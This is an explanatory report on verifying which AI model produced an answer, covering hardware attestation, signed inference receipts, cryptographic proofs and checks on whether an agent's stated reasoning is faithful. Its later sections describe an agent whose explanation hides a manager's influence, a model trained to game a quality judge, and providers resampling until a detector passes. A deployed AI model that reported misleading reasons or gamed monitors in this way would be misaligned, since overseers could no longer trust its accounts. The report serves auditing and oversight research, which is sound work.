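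Once the reports pass verification, a key server can send the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights. A developer can use this to let another company host its model. If the host alters the software, the measurements change, the server withholds the key and the host can't run the model. Releasing the key this way gives an auditor much less assurance when the developer hosts the model itself, because the developer can run an unencrypted copy on any machine.

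Boot measurements also don't cover everything that happens after boot. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many clouds use to manage their servers, can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. Their system therefore gives the keys only to the model's program, after a second attestation of that program. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory. Some of the researchers work for Scontain, the company that makes the software they used.

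### Whom the auditor has to trust

NVIDIA runs an attestation service that checks the CPU and GPU evidence together. An auditor who uses it has to trust its result. The auditor can check the signatures locally instead, but still depends on the chip makers for certificates, lists of revoked devices and the GPU's reference values.

The chip makers also have to keep their signing keys secret and certify only genuine devices. Anyone who obtained a valid key could sign false reports that pass every check. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, acknowledges that side-channel attacks remain a real risk. These attacks exploit subtle leaks of information from the protected area. The article adds that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. A company that does this both operates the machine and vouches for it, so it could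 deceive a customer without having to collude with a separate chip maker.

The reference value for the serving software is the hardest to get from an independent source. If the provider supplies it, a match shows only that the provider ran the program it chose, and that program might send every tenth order to a cheaper model. The Trusted Computing Group therefore considers such a hash meaningful only when it belongs to code that someone has audited or that the public can inspect. A public log of released versions also helps because it stops an operator from running a malicious version and hiding it afterwards, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code.

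### Tying one response to the attested machine

A report that passes all these checks still contains nothing about the order to supplier B. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a provider could pass it on one machine and answer the company's requests from another. A customer who sees a valid report may overlook this and assume the report covers every answer.

Fresh attestation for each order would be slow. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for a CPU and GPU together, but had to skip one signature check and some of the GPU's measurements because their tools didn't yet support the hardware. Instead, the serving software usually signs a receipt, which is a short record of each response. When the software starts, it creates a key pair inside the TEE. The private key stays there and is used to sign the receipts, and the processor includes a hash of the public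 key in its signed report.

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format for these records. It is an individual's draft, submitted to the internet standards body IETF, and not an agreed standard. TDX reserves 64 bytes of its report for data of the software's choosing, exactly the length of a SHA-512 hash. In simplified form, the draft fills them with

report data = SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ connection key ‖ receipt key ‖ nonce)

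The auditor recomputes this hash from the values the provider supplies and compares it with the one in the report. If the two hashes match, the receipt key belongs to the attested software. The connection key lets the company check that its encrypted connection ends inside the TEE before sending the two quotes and the email.

The table lists the main fields of a receipt for the order to supplier B, and what the provider could do if a field were missing or unchecked.

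| Field | Content for this order | What its absence would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The contracted model's files | Loading a cheaper model into the approved software |
| Hash of the request | The quotes, the manager's email and any settings the company sent | Presenting a receipt for a different prompt, such as one without the email |
| Hash of the response | The paragraph about price and the order to B | Rewriting the paragraph or changing the supplier after the run |
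| Hash of the attestation report | The report that contains the receipt key's hash | Signing receipts on an ordinary server with any key |
| Measurements | The registers for the firmware, operating system and serving software | Running a different program on a genuine chip |
| Nonce | A random number the company chose for this order | Reusing an old receipt and answer for an identical request |

The auditor can compute the request and response hashes from the company's own copies. Another source has to confirm which weight hash belongs to the contracted model, as with a cryptographic commitment.

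Even if every field is present, Tsyrulnikov notes that the hashes identify the request and the response but don't prove the model produced the response from the request. A hash of the weights also doesn't prove the model used those weights, because the software could hash one file and load another. To rule out these possibilities, the auditor has to rely on a review of the measured software. The review should also look for hidden instructions, since the request hash may cover only the text the company sent.

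Receipts can also leave out measurements. On TDX, the registers that usually identify the application are optional in the draft, so an auditor who compares only the registers in the receipt might never check which program ran. The auditor has to require those registers and reject any machine in debug mode, because the protection doesn't hold there. A receipt also has a field that the software can set to label itself a "production" system, but this isn't evidence, because software built to deceive the auditor could set the same label.

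A receipt also doesn't show how many times the provider ran the request, so the provider could still run it repeatedly and send only the receipt for a run that chose B. Receipts have sequence numbers, but other customers' requests also use them up, so the company can't tell whether a gap is suspicious. The draft has no separate field for the random seed, so a company that sets the seed itself would have to include it in the request.

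Finally, the draft covers only the CPU's attestation. A provider can issue these receipts from a server with a confidential GPU, but the auditor has to verify the GPU separately. IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another draft, lists several overlapping proposals for signed receipts, so a company with more than one provider may have to handle more than one format.

### An attested gateway in front of an unattested model

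Many companies reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards each request to one of several hosts. If the gateway runs in a TEE but the host uses an ordinary server, the gateway can still supply a valid report and a valid receipt with the correct hashes of the request and response. An auditor could use these to confirm that the gateway forwarded the company's prompt and returned the host's answer unchanged. But the host could have run any model, and any hash of the weights in the receipt would just be the value the host reported to the gateway.

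Phala says its report describes its gateway and not every host's machine. When a host uses a TEE, the gateway checks the host's evidence and stores it in a separate record, and the receipt contains the record's identifier. If the check fails, the gateway does not forward the request. Phala's *Receipts and sessions* explains that the receipt contains only the gateway's assertion about the host, so an independent auditor also has to verify the evidence in the record.

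The evidence covers different things for different hosts. Phala labels each claim about a host as asserted, refuted or unknown, and gives its source. A claim based on verified hardware evidence is stronger than one the host merely published. For the order to B, the record might contain verified hardware evidence for the host's CPU but list the origin of the weights as "unknown". The auditor should then treat the origin of the weights as unproven, even though the receipt is valid.

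### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with and without confidential computing. Both work at Confidential.ai, not NVIDIA. With well-configured software, confidential computing reduced throughput by about 1% to 3%.

Protection slows communication between the CPU and GPU but hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic. The CPU sends the GPU work in small pieces, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test with eight simultaneous requests, generating the next token for all of them took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The CPU sent about 185 pieces per step, so encryption added about 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds), nearly the whole difference. Bundling the pieces removes most of this delay.

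Standard serving software did much worse. On a single GPU it lost 34% to 39% of throughput, because the GPU had to wait while each new token was sent back to the CPU. Moving this transfer into the background brought the loss below 1%. When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them causes a further slowdown that software can't remove. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048. A model writing a short purchase order would be nearer the 14.4% loss.

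Other measurements vary just as widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared Intel processors with NVIDIA's older H100 GPU, using hardware and support from Intel.

| Source | Hardware and conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 GPUs, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
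| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 GPU | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor with TDX, no GPU | About 5–10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two Intel processors with TDX, no GPU | 12–24% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 GPU, prompts and replies of 128 tokens | 35–63% |
| NVIDIA | B300 GPUs, seven levels of load | 1.0–7.5% |

The high losses on the H200 come from a small model with short prompts and replies. They were worst when the server handled one request at a time, because the GPU had little to compute and encrypted transfers took up a larger share of the time. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and its own results range from 92.5% to 99%. These figures agree with the Blackwell benchmark for well-configured systems, but a provider with standard software is unlikely to match them.

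Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, while the Intel processors encrypt theirs. They also found that a confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU for small models with few simultaneous requests.

The worst result in the table is a 63% loss of throughput, which makes a run take about 2.7 times as long. This is far below the overhead of FlashProve's proofs.

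### Checking an untrusted GPU from a TEE

Many GPUs have no confidential mode, but a provider can still use one if a CPU with a TEE checks its work. The auditor then doesn't have to trust the GPU's maker. Earlier systems sent only the matrix products to the GPU, checked them with Freivalds' method and calculated everything else inside the TEE. This is slow for language models because attention produces large tables of scores, which the GPU and CPU have to pass back and forth for the softmax step.

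*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, a system that leaves the main attention calculations on the GPU. The TEE then has to check two kinds of result, matrix products and exponentials.

For the matrix products, it uses a version of Freivalds' method that tolerates rounding. The GPU claims that U is the product of E and V. The TEE picks a secret list w of normally distributed random numbers and accepts the claim if no entry of

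E(Vw) − Uw

is larger than a tolerance ε in magnitude. Let σ be the size of the error in the worst row of U. A wrong result passes one check with probability at most 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the error is ten times the tolerance, this is about 8%, and ten independent checks reduce it to almost nothing. If the error equals the tolerance, the bound is 68% for one check and about 2% for ten.

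For the exponentials, the TEE uses the fact that the logarithm of e<sup>s</sup> is s. It picks secret whole numbers a<sub>i</sub> and tests whether

Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub> log y<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>

up to rounding, where s<sub>i</sub> are the attention scores and y<sub>i</sub> are the GPU's results. Take scores of 1 and 2 and secret numbers 3 and 1. The right side is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The correct exponentials, 2.718 and 7.389, also give 5 on the left. If the GPU reported 7.5 instead of 7.389, the left side would be about 5.015. The GPU could change the first result to cancel the error, but only if it knew or guessed the ratio of the secret numbers.

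The TEE can work out the right side from the inputs to attention without computing every score, and needs only one logarithm for each row of the table. In tests with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, these checks were 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the calculations inside the TEE. On four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn produced the first token after a 6,000-token prompt 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than the earlier approach. Chen and colleagues found VeriAttn about a hundred times faster than the proof system zkLLM. Their main results don't include the speed of an unprotected GPU, so they don't show how much speed a provider would lose by adding the checks.

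An auditor would still need an attestation report for the CPU, because the checks are only as trustworthy as the program that performs them. The design also does not keep data confidential. The operator could read the suppliers' quotes and the model's weights on the GPU, so the design is unsuitable for running a closed model on someone else's hardware.

VeriAttn caught all 4,000 errors that the researchers introduced and never rejected a correct result. But they introduced these errors by changing random entries by at least 0.01. A dishonest provider would choose its errors more carefully and, as with other approximate checks, could keep each one within the tolerance, which the researchers set at twice the largest deviation they saw in honest runs.

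## Where attestation is in use and how far it can be trusted

Apple, Google, Meta and several smaller companies already run AI models on attested hardware, mainly to keep users' data private. Proving which model answered is at most a by-product. The two overlap because a user can't know that a server keeps a message private without knowing what software the server runs.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

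Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that each server provides an attestation to the user's device. The device encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log can read it.

Outsiders can inspect the software behind those measurements. Apple promises to publish every production release within 90 days of logging it, along with some of the source code. A flawed release could therefore handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple examined it, but Apple couldn't remove it from the log without being detected. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers run a release on a Mac with demonstration models. They can study the serving software this way, but not how the production model answers.

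Apple also hides who sent each request, to stop an attacker from steering one person's requests to a compromised machine. A relay run by another company removes the user's network address, and the content stays encrypted until it reaches an attested server. Hiding the sender would also make it harder for a provider to recognise an auditor's requests and handle only those honestly.

At first, Apple made the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres, so users had to trust one company for all three. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also use Google Cloud, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), the attestation of any component that could leak user data relies on keys from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps a ledger of every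 Google machine in the system. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that some protections were not yet in place at the announcement and that Apple planned to add them during beta testing.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's system, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models for features that handle sensitive data such as private messages and screen content. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a chain of servers. The user's device checks the first server's attestation and sets up an encrypted connection to it. That server passes the request to others, which run on AMD's confidential virtual machines or on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google says its hardened TPU platform offers protection comparable to a typical TEE.

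Google's internal systems, not the user's device, check the servers that run Gemini by comparing each server's attestation with Google's own reference values. This protects users from a rogue employee or an intruder, but someone who suspects Google itself has to rely on Google's check.

Google publishes a hash of each server program before using it. Outsiders can tell from a new hash that the program has changed, but they can't work out the program's code from the hash. An outside firm, NCC Group, reviewed the system, and Google published a summary of the findings. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

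### Other services and designs

A business that wants to rent an open-weight model can choose a host that runs it in a TEE, such as Tinfoil. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that Tinfoil's measurement includes a configuration file. A small program that runs first at startup enforces that file, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report. The customer's software checks the report before it sends any data. This arrangement would suit the company in the supplier example better than Apple's or Google's. Because the weights are public, the company's auditor could hash them and compare the result with the hash in the configuration, provided the host includes it there.

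Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference in June 2025. The design keeps the user's data and the model's weights encrypted except inside an attested environment, which protects both from the people who run the servers. They presented it as research, not as a service customers could use.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that lets customers run a developer's model on their own infrastructure. The weights are encrypted, and only attested machines receive the key. The developer signs the conditions a machine must meet and can withdraw access later, but withdrawing it wouldn't recover weights that someone had already copied.

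Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports OPAQUE's claim that it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public demonstration instead runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A developer who passes them all knows that the protocol's logic works, but still has to test the actual hardware.

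| System | Who checks the attestation | What outsiders can inspect | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Software releases and some source code | Privacy |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google, except for the first server, which the user's device checks | Hashes of the software and a summary of an outside review | Privacy |
| Tinfoil | The customer's software | Source code | Privacy |
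| Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design | No public service | The published design | Privacy and protection of weights |
| Weight Custody Manifest | The developer's key server | The specification and test programs | Protection of weights |

Neither Apple nor Google describes a receipt that would let a user show which weights produced a particular answer. Apple comes closer because its servers protect model files from alteration the same way they protect code, but users still have to trust Apple about which model those files contain. Anthropic's FlashProve is still a prototype. By Google's and Anthropic's own accounts, users of Gemini or Claude can't yet check for themselves which model answered.

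Some proposals aim at such proof. A draft that Sharif submitted to the IETF would have providers sign every output with a key tied to a specific copy of a model. One reason it gives is that providers could silently substitute weaker models. OPAQUE (2026) has announced TRACE, a format for recording what software ran, which policies applied and which tools an agent used. For the purchasing agent, such a record could show that the attested software called the ordering tool.

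### Physical attacks on protected memory

All these systems depend on the hardware to protect the secrets it holds. Around October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that overcame the memory encryption of server processors. Each attack required physical access to the machine, but the equipment was cheap.

| Attack | Hardware | Rough cost of equipment | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
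| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | $50 | Access to protected data on Intel, false attestations on AMD |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel, keys of protected programs on AMD |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. It matters for TDX because the Intel program that signs TDX reports runs inside SGX. TEE.fail was the most serious of the three for AI services because it worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory. With a forged CPU report, an operator can make an unprotected virtual machine look like a confidential one and pair it with a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU, so the attack doesn't require breaking the GPU.

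Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these protections to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD planned no fix. That exclusion makes sense for their intended customers. Gloria Z explains that trusted hardware was mainly meant to keep out people who control the software, such as system administrators, while cameras and locked cages would deter a dishonest employee from tampering with the machines.

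The exclusion is much harder to accept when the auditor suspects the provider. A provider that owns its servers controls the cameras and the cages, and can spend as long as it likes with a machine. If it rents servers from a separate cloud company, it needs that company's help to get physical access to them. An auditor therefore has better evidence when the provider and the machine's operator are different companies with little reason to collude.

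### What someone can do with an extracted key

Attestation works only while the signing key stays inside the processor. Anyone who extracts the key can sign any measurements they like.

For the order to supplier B, the provider could run a cheap model on an ordinary server. The provider would copy the approved software's measurements into a false report, then add the auditor's nonce and the hash of a receipt key it had made itself. The report's signature would be valid and its measurements would match the reference values. The provider could then sign a receipt pairing any reply with any hash of the weights.

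If the auditor accepts reports from any genuine processor, the provider could buy one server, extract its key and sign reports for thousands of unprotected machines. Accepting only devices on a fixed list makes this harder, because the provider would need a key from one of those devices. Apple's ledger of Google machines can serve as such a list. Requiring keys from two vendors' chips also helps, because an attacker has to defeat both chips, though someone with physical access to the machine may be able to reach both.

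Once someone extracts the key, older reports become doubtful too. An auditor can still rely on a report if they can show it arrived before the extraction, but an outsider will rarely know when the key was extracted.

A chip maker that learns of a leaked key can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject reports signed with that key. But as Help Net Security points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the key. The chip maker has to learn of the leak another way, such as from researchers or by noticing the same key in use in too many places.

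When a weakness affects an entire generation of chips, revoking them all would also lock out the honest operators who use them. If the weakness is in firmware, the manufacturer can release a patch, and verifiers can reject any report that lists an older version. A weakness in the memory encryption itself may have no such patch.

Apple, by contrast, plans for attackers with physical access. It photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution during manufacturing, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. Apple accepts that a skilled attacker might still compromise a few machines, and tries to make an attack on many of them expensive and easy to notice. These measures offer reassurance about thieves and dishonest staff, but less to a user who suspects Apple itself, who must rely mainly on the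 outside observer and the published software.

Some attacks need no physical access. Gloria Z lists several in which software on the same machine made a processor reveal protected data or caused calculation errors that leaked keys. Manufacturers can patch many of these flaws, so an auditor has to keep the list of acceptable firmware versions up to date.

### Software that passes the check and still misbehaves

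Even with perfect hardware, the measurement may leave out something that affects the answer. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages and identified incomplete measurements as a major source of vulnerabilities. Gloria Z lists feature flags, environment variables and startup options among the settings a measurement has to cover. If the purchasing agent's server had an unmeasured setting that sent requests to a smaller model at busy times, the provider could turn it on without changing any hash in the report.

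A hash of the weights can be incomplete in the same way. If the software hashes the numbers 1 to 6 without recording how they are arranged, a matrix with two rows and one with three will have the same hash. If it hashes a 16-bit file before rounding the weights to 4 bits, it will report the hash of a model it doesn't run.

The software can also be faulty even when the measurement is complete. For instance, attestation would accurately identify a program with a bug that cuts off long prompts. If the bug removed supplier A's delivery date, the order to supplier B would be based on an incomplete prompt, but the attestation evidence would still be valid. Someone has to find such mistakes by reading and testing the code.

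The auditor also needs to know that the running program came from the code that somebody reviewed. Ideally, anyone could compile the published source and get a file with the same hash as the running program. Gloria Z notes that this is still unusual and especially difficult for AI companies that keep parts of their software secret. A common substitute is for a trusted outside service to compile the program and sign a statement about it, but then the auditor has to trust that service too.

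### Using attestation to oversee AI developers

A regulator has much the same problem as the company's auditor. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware backed compute governance* notes that a developer might train a model that meets safety requirements but have no way to prove that it deployed that model. Several proposals would use attestation to provide that proof.

Gloria Z wrote her analysis during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its views are her own, not necessarily the institute's. She argues that a regulator could oversee AI use without anyone reading users' conversations, by requiring software that passes every request through access controls and safety filters and logs how much computation it used. The hardware would attest that this software was running. Companies already have a commercial reason to solve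 many of the same problems for their privacy products, so regulators could build on that work.

Attestation could also limit what monitors examine. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes that the monitor and the monitored party sign a plan stating what the monitor may look for. An open-source model inside a TEE would then carry out the plan without evaluating questions outside it, and both parties would have to sign any change. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out that better hardware won't settle what such a system should do or what happens when it makes a mistake. The parties have to agree on both, whether an evaluator is auditing a friendly laboratory or two hostile states are checking each other.

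*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes two deployments of software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The software combines several privacy technologies so that outsiders can audit a system without seeing sensitive data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with international rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in those data centres and a separate data centre that all sides had checked.

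The hardest problem for such agreements is computation that nobody reports. Attestation describes one virtual machine, and the operator can start a second one on the same computer with a different model and no monitoring. Gloria Z gives a rough example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the operator hides 1% of this capacity, the hidden part performs

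0.01 × 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second

At that rate, it would take 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or nearly four months, to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. Inspectors would have to look for the missing 1% by other means. They could compare the reported work with the site's power use and network traffic, or repeat a random sample of it. They could also demand quick calculations that a GPU can complete in time only if it has the declared weights in memory. Gloria Z considers it an open question whether these checks together would give a tight enough limit.

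A government would also be a far more capable opponent than a company trying to save money. It could tamper with machines before inspectors arrived and pressure the chip makers in its own country. Since these companies create or certify the keys, one that cooperated could produce valid reports for machines that don't exist. Gloria Z considers this dependence on a few manufacturers the biggest unsolved problem. She suggests spreading trust across several keys and using chips with published designs, such as those from the OpenTitan project. Inspectors would still need to know that the factory had built the chip to the published design.

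Some readers of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* were less hopeful. One argued on the forum LessWrong that knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run would help only a little, because dangerous AI work might not need such data centres. Another rejected the technology altogether, arguing that companies had spent decades using it to restrict what people can do with their own devices.

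## Tying the stated reasoning to a verified run

With attested hardware or a cryptographic proof, the auditor can establish which model wrote the paragraph about price. The auditor also wants a guarantee that price determined the order to supplier B in that run, as described in the paragraph. To prove this, the provider would need an exact definition of what it means for a text to describe a computation, and researchers have not agreed on one.

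### What the provider would have to prove

Every proof system checks a relation, which is a condition a program can evaluate as true or false. The relation for the execution question, described earlier, contains only numbers and fixed operations.

The relation has to include everything that matters, because a proof covers only what its statement contains. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) develops proofs for reward models, which score another model's responses. The statement being proved includes the request, the weights, the number format and the version of the checking program. For comparison, the paper tests a generic proof that does not tie the score to such details. That proof stayed valid after six kinds of detail were changed, so a provider could, for example, pass off a score as belonging to a different request.

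Definitions of faithfulness are much looser. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) gives its model judge a definition in words: faithful reasoning should reflect the internal process that led to the answer, though it may contain mistakes. Lv and colleagues use similar wording and add an "uncertain" label for steps that an annotator can't settle from the text. Both definitions refer to the model's internal process, but the judge receives only the text.

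Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, come closer to a formula. They compare a prompt with a second version in which someone has changed the factor that the reasoning called decisive. In simplified form, their score is

φ = 1[the reasoning explains the difference between the two cases] − 1

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so φ is 0 for faithful reasoning and −1 otherwise. But the condition is still written in ordinary English, and Pres and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether it holds.

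One could replace the English with an exact test, but there are several, and they give different results. For example, an agent might add up three numbers and order from B if the total is positive. B's lower price contributes 5, the manager's preference 6 and A's faster delivery −9, for a total of 2. The agent orders from B and writes that it did so because of the price.

| Exact test | Calculation | Result |
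|---|---|---|
| Without the stated reason, the order changes | 6 − 9 = −3, so A | Faithful |
| Without any one fact that the text omits, the order stays the same | Without the manager: 5 − 9 = −4, so A | Unfaithful |
| The text names the largest contribution to the chosen answer | The manager's 6 exceeds the price's 5 | Unfaithful |

A provider could prove the first result and advertise it as a proof of faithfulness, but the company would still not know about the email. In a real network, someone would also have to decide which activations represent "price" before running any of these tests. The information-flow measures described earlier don't require that step, but a text that omits the email can satisfy all of them.

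### Proving that a faithfulness test ran

A judge model or a probe is a program, so the provider can attest or prove that it ran and what it returned, even if nobody can prove that its verdict is right.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a provider who won't reveal the model's weights and an auditor who won't reveal the test. The auditor has good reason for secrecy, since a provider who knew the questions could train the model to pass. The protocol works as follows:

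1. The provider and the auditor check the attestation of a newly started TEE. The provider sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test code and data.
2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that the test code can't interfere with the rest of the software, and calculates one overall score.
3. It signs a record that links the score to hashes of the model, the code and the data, and publishes the record in a public log.
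4. When a customer later uses the model, the TEE loads it only if its hash matches the log. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score.

With such an attestation, the company would know that the model behind the order to B is the one the auditor tested. The prototype ran three ordinary benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. A hint test should fit the same protocol, because it needs only prompts, replies and a program that counts them. The audit could produce a score such as "mentions the manager's line in 40% of the orders it decides". This score would accompany every order, but it couldn't show which orders had a misleading explanation because it is an average.

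The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on a CPU at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on an unprotected GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the protected CPU and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, which is for a CPU without protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times. The 4-bit model scored 51.4% on general knowledge, against 58.9% for the 16-bit model, so a test of a compressed copy only approximates a test of the full model.

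To check individual orders, the test has to run on each reply. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for guardrails, programs that check an agent's replies or actions against safety rules. The TEE loads and measures a public program containing the guardrail, then loads the developer's private agent. Each attestation covers that program, the user's request and the reply. The system was about 34% slower on average than one without a TEE, and it detected every simulated attempt to alter the guardrail, the attestation or the reply.

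A faithfulness detector could replace the guardrail. However, the agents in this study used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the attestation did not show which model wrote the reply. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, was also a model that ran on an outside service, and the attestation covered the code that called it but not its weights.

A provider could also use cryptographic proofs for this. Liao and colleagues' method for reward models might work for a faithfulness judge that gives each text a score, since the two have much the same form. Their proofs for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. The proofs start from the numbers that represent the text, so someone else has to confirm that those numbers match what the agent wrote.

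*ExpProof* (2025) verifies a separate explanation, made with a method called LIME, instead of the stated reasoning. LIME changes the input in many small ways, runs the model on each version and fits a weighted sum that approximates the answers. The weights estimate how much each part of the input mattered. The provider commits in advance to the model and to the random number that determines the changes, so it can't choose changes that give a convenient explanation. It then proves that the explanation is close to the best possible fit by supplying a lower bound on the quantity that LIME minimises. If the bound is 0.51 and the explanation achieves 0.52, no other fit can be better by more than 0.01.

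For the supplier order, LIME might give the manager's line a weight of 0.6 and the price 0.2, which the auditor could compare with the agent's paragraph. This would be slow for a language model. If proving each run took nine seconds, as with FlashProve, 300 changed prompts would take 45 minutes. The weights also come from a simplified model of how the agent behaves on similar prompts, so they may not reflect what happened in the original run.

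### How the detector's errors carry over

Suppose 10% of explanations are unfaithful, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, 1,000 have an unfaithful explanation. The detector flags 900 of them and misses 100. It also flags 450 of the 9,000 faithful ones, so 900 of its 1,350 flags (about 67%) are correct. Of the 8,650 explanations that pass, 100 (about 1.2%) are unfaithful.

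In general, if a share u of explanations is unfaithful, the detector catches a share s of these and it wrongly flags a share w of the others, then

share of passed explanations that are unfaithful = u(1 − s) / (u(1 − s) + (1 − u)(1 − w))

The result depends heavily on u, which the auditor usually doesn't know:

| Explanations that are unfaithful | Unfaithful ones caught | Faithful ones wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Passed explanations that are unfaithful |
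|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 90% | 5% | 96% | 14% |
| 10% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 3.6% |

The last row is closer to current detectors, since VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy of about 75%. Attestation guarantees that the provider ran the detector and reported its output, but the detector makes the same mistakes inside a TEE as outside. Jin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test and that 41% of its flags were wrong. They warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

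The error rates also hold only if nobody is trying to fool the detector. If the detector's code is public, as in Jin and colleagues' system, a provider can keep generating explanations until one passes. If each unfaithful explanation has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but the provider could also train its model to fool the detector.

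Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) report such an experiment in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, using a judge of answer quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score highly with the judge. It scored 0.89, almost the same as an honest 70-billion-parameter model's 0.91, but human evaluators gave it 0.52 and the larger model 0.88. Keeping the detector secret inside the TEE, as in an attestable audit, would make this kind of training harder, but then customers couldn't examine the detector themselves.

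### Computing the answer only from the text

A developer can build the system so that only the stated reasoning can determine the answer, instead of testing whether it did. Lyu and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name Faithful Chain-of-Thought. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes how the model first translates the question into a formal language such as Python, the logic language Datalog or the planning language PDDL. A conventional program then computes the answer from the translation.

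*Logic-LM* (2023) uses the same approach for logic problems, with a deterministic solver. The paper describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. The reasoning can also be called faithful when the formulation is wrong, because the formulation still determines the solver's answer, and an auditor could see why that answer is wrong. Either fixed rules or another language model then translates the solver's result into ordinary language. Fixed rules are safer, because a language model might change the result.

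The purchasing agent could write the rule "Order from the cheaper supplier unless it delivers more than 10 days later than the other." B is cheaper and delivers a week later than A, so a program that applies the rule orders from B. In the earlier notation, P(a|x, c) has become P(a|c), so the manager's line can now affect the order only through the text. The auditor can repeat this step on any computer.

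The line can still affect which rule the agent writes. If the agent had set the limit at 5 days, the program would have ordered from A. The agent might have picked 10 days because the manager favours B, and nothing in the rule would show it. The company could prevent this by having the agent write the rule before it sees the quotes or the email, or by writing the rule itself. The agent would then only have to copy prices and dates from the quotes, and the auditor can check those against the quotes.

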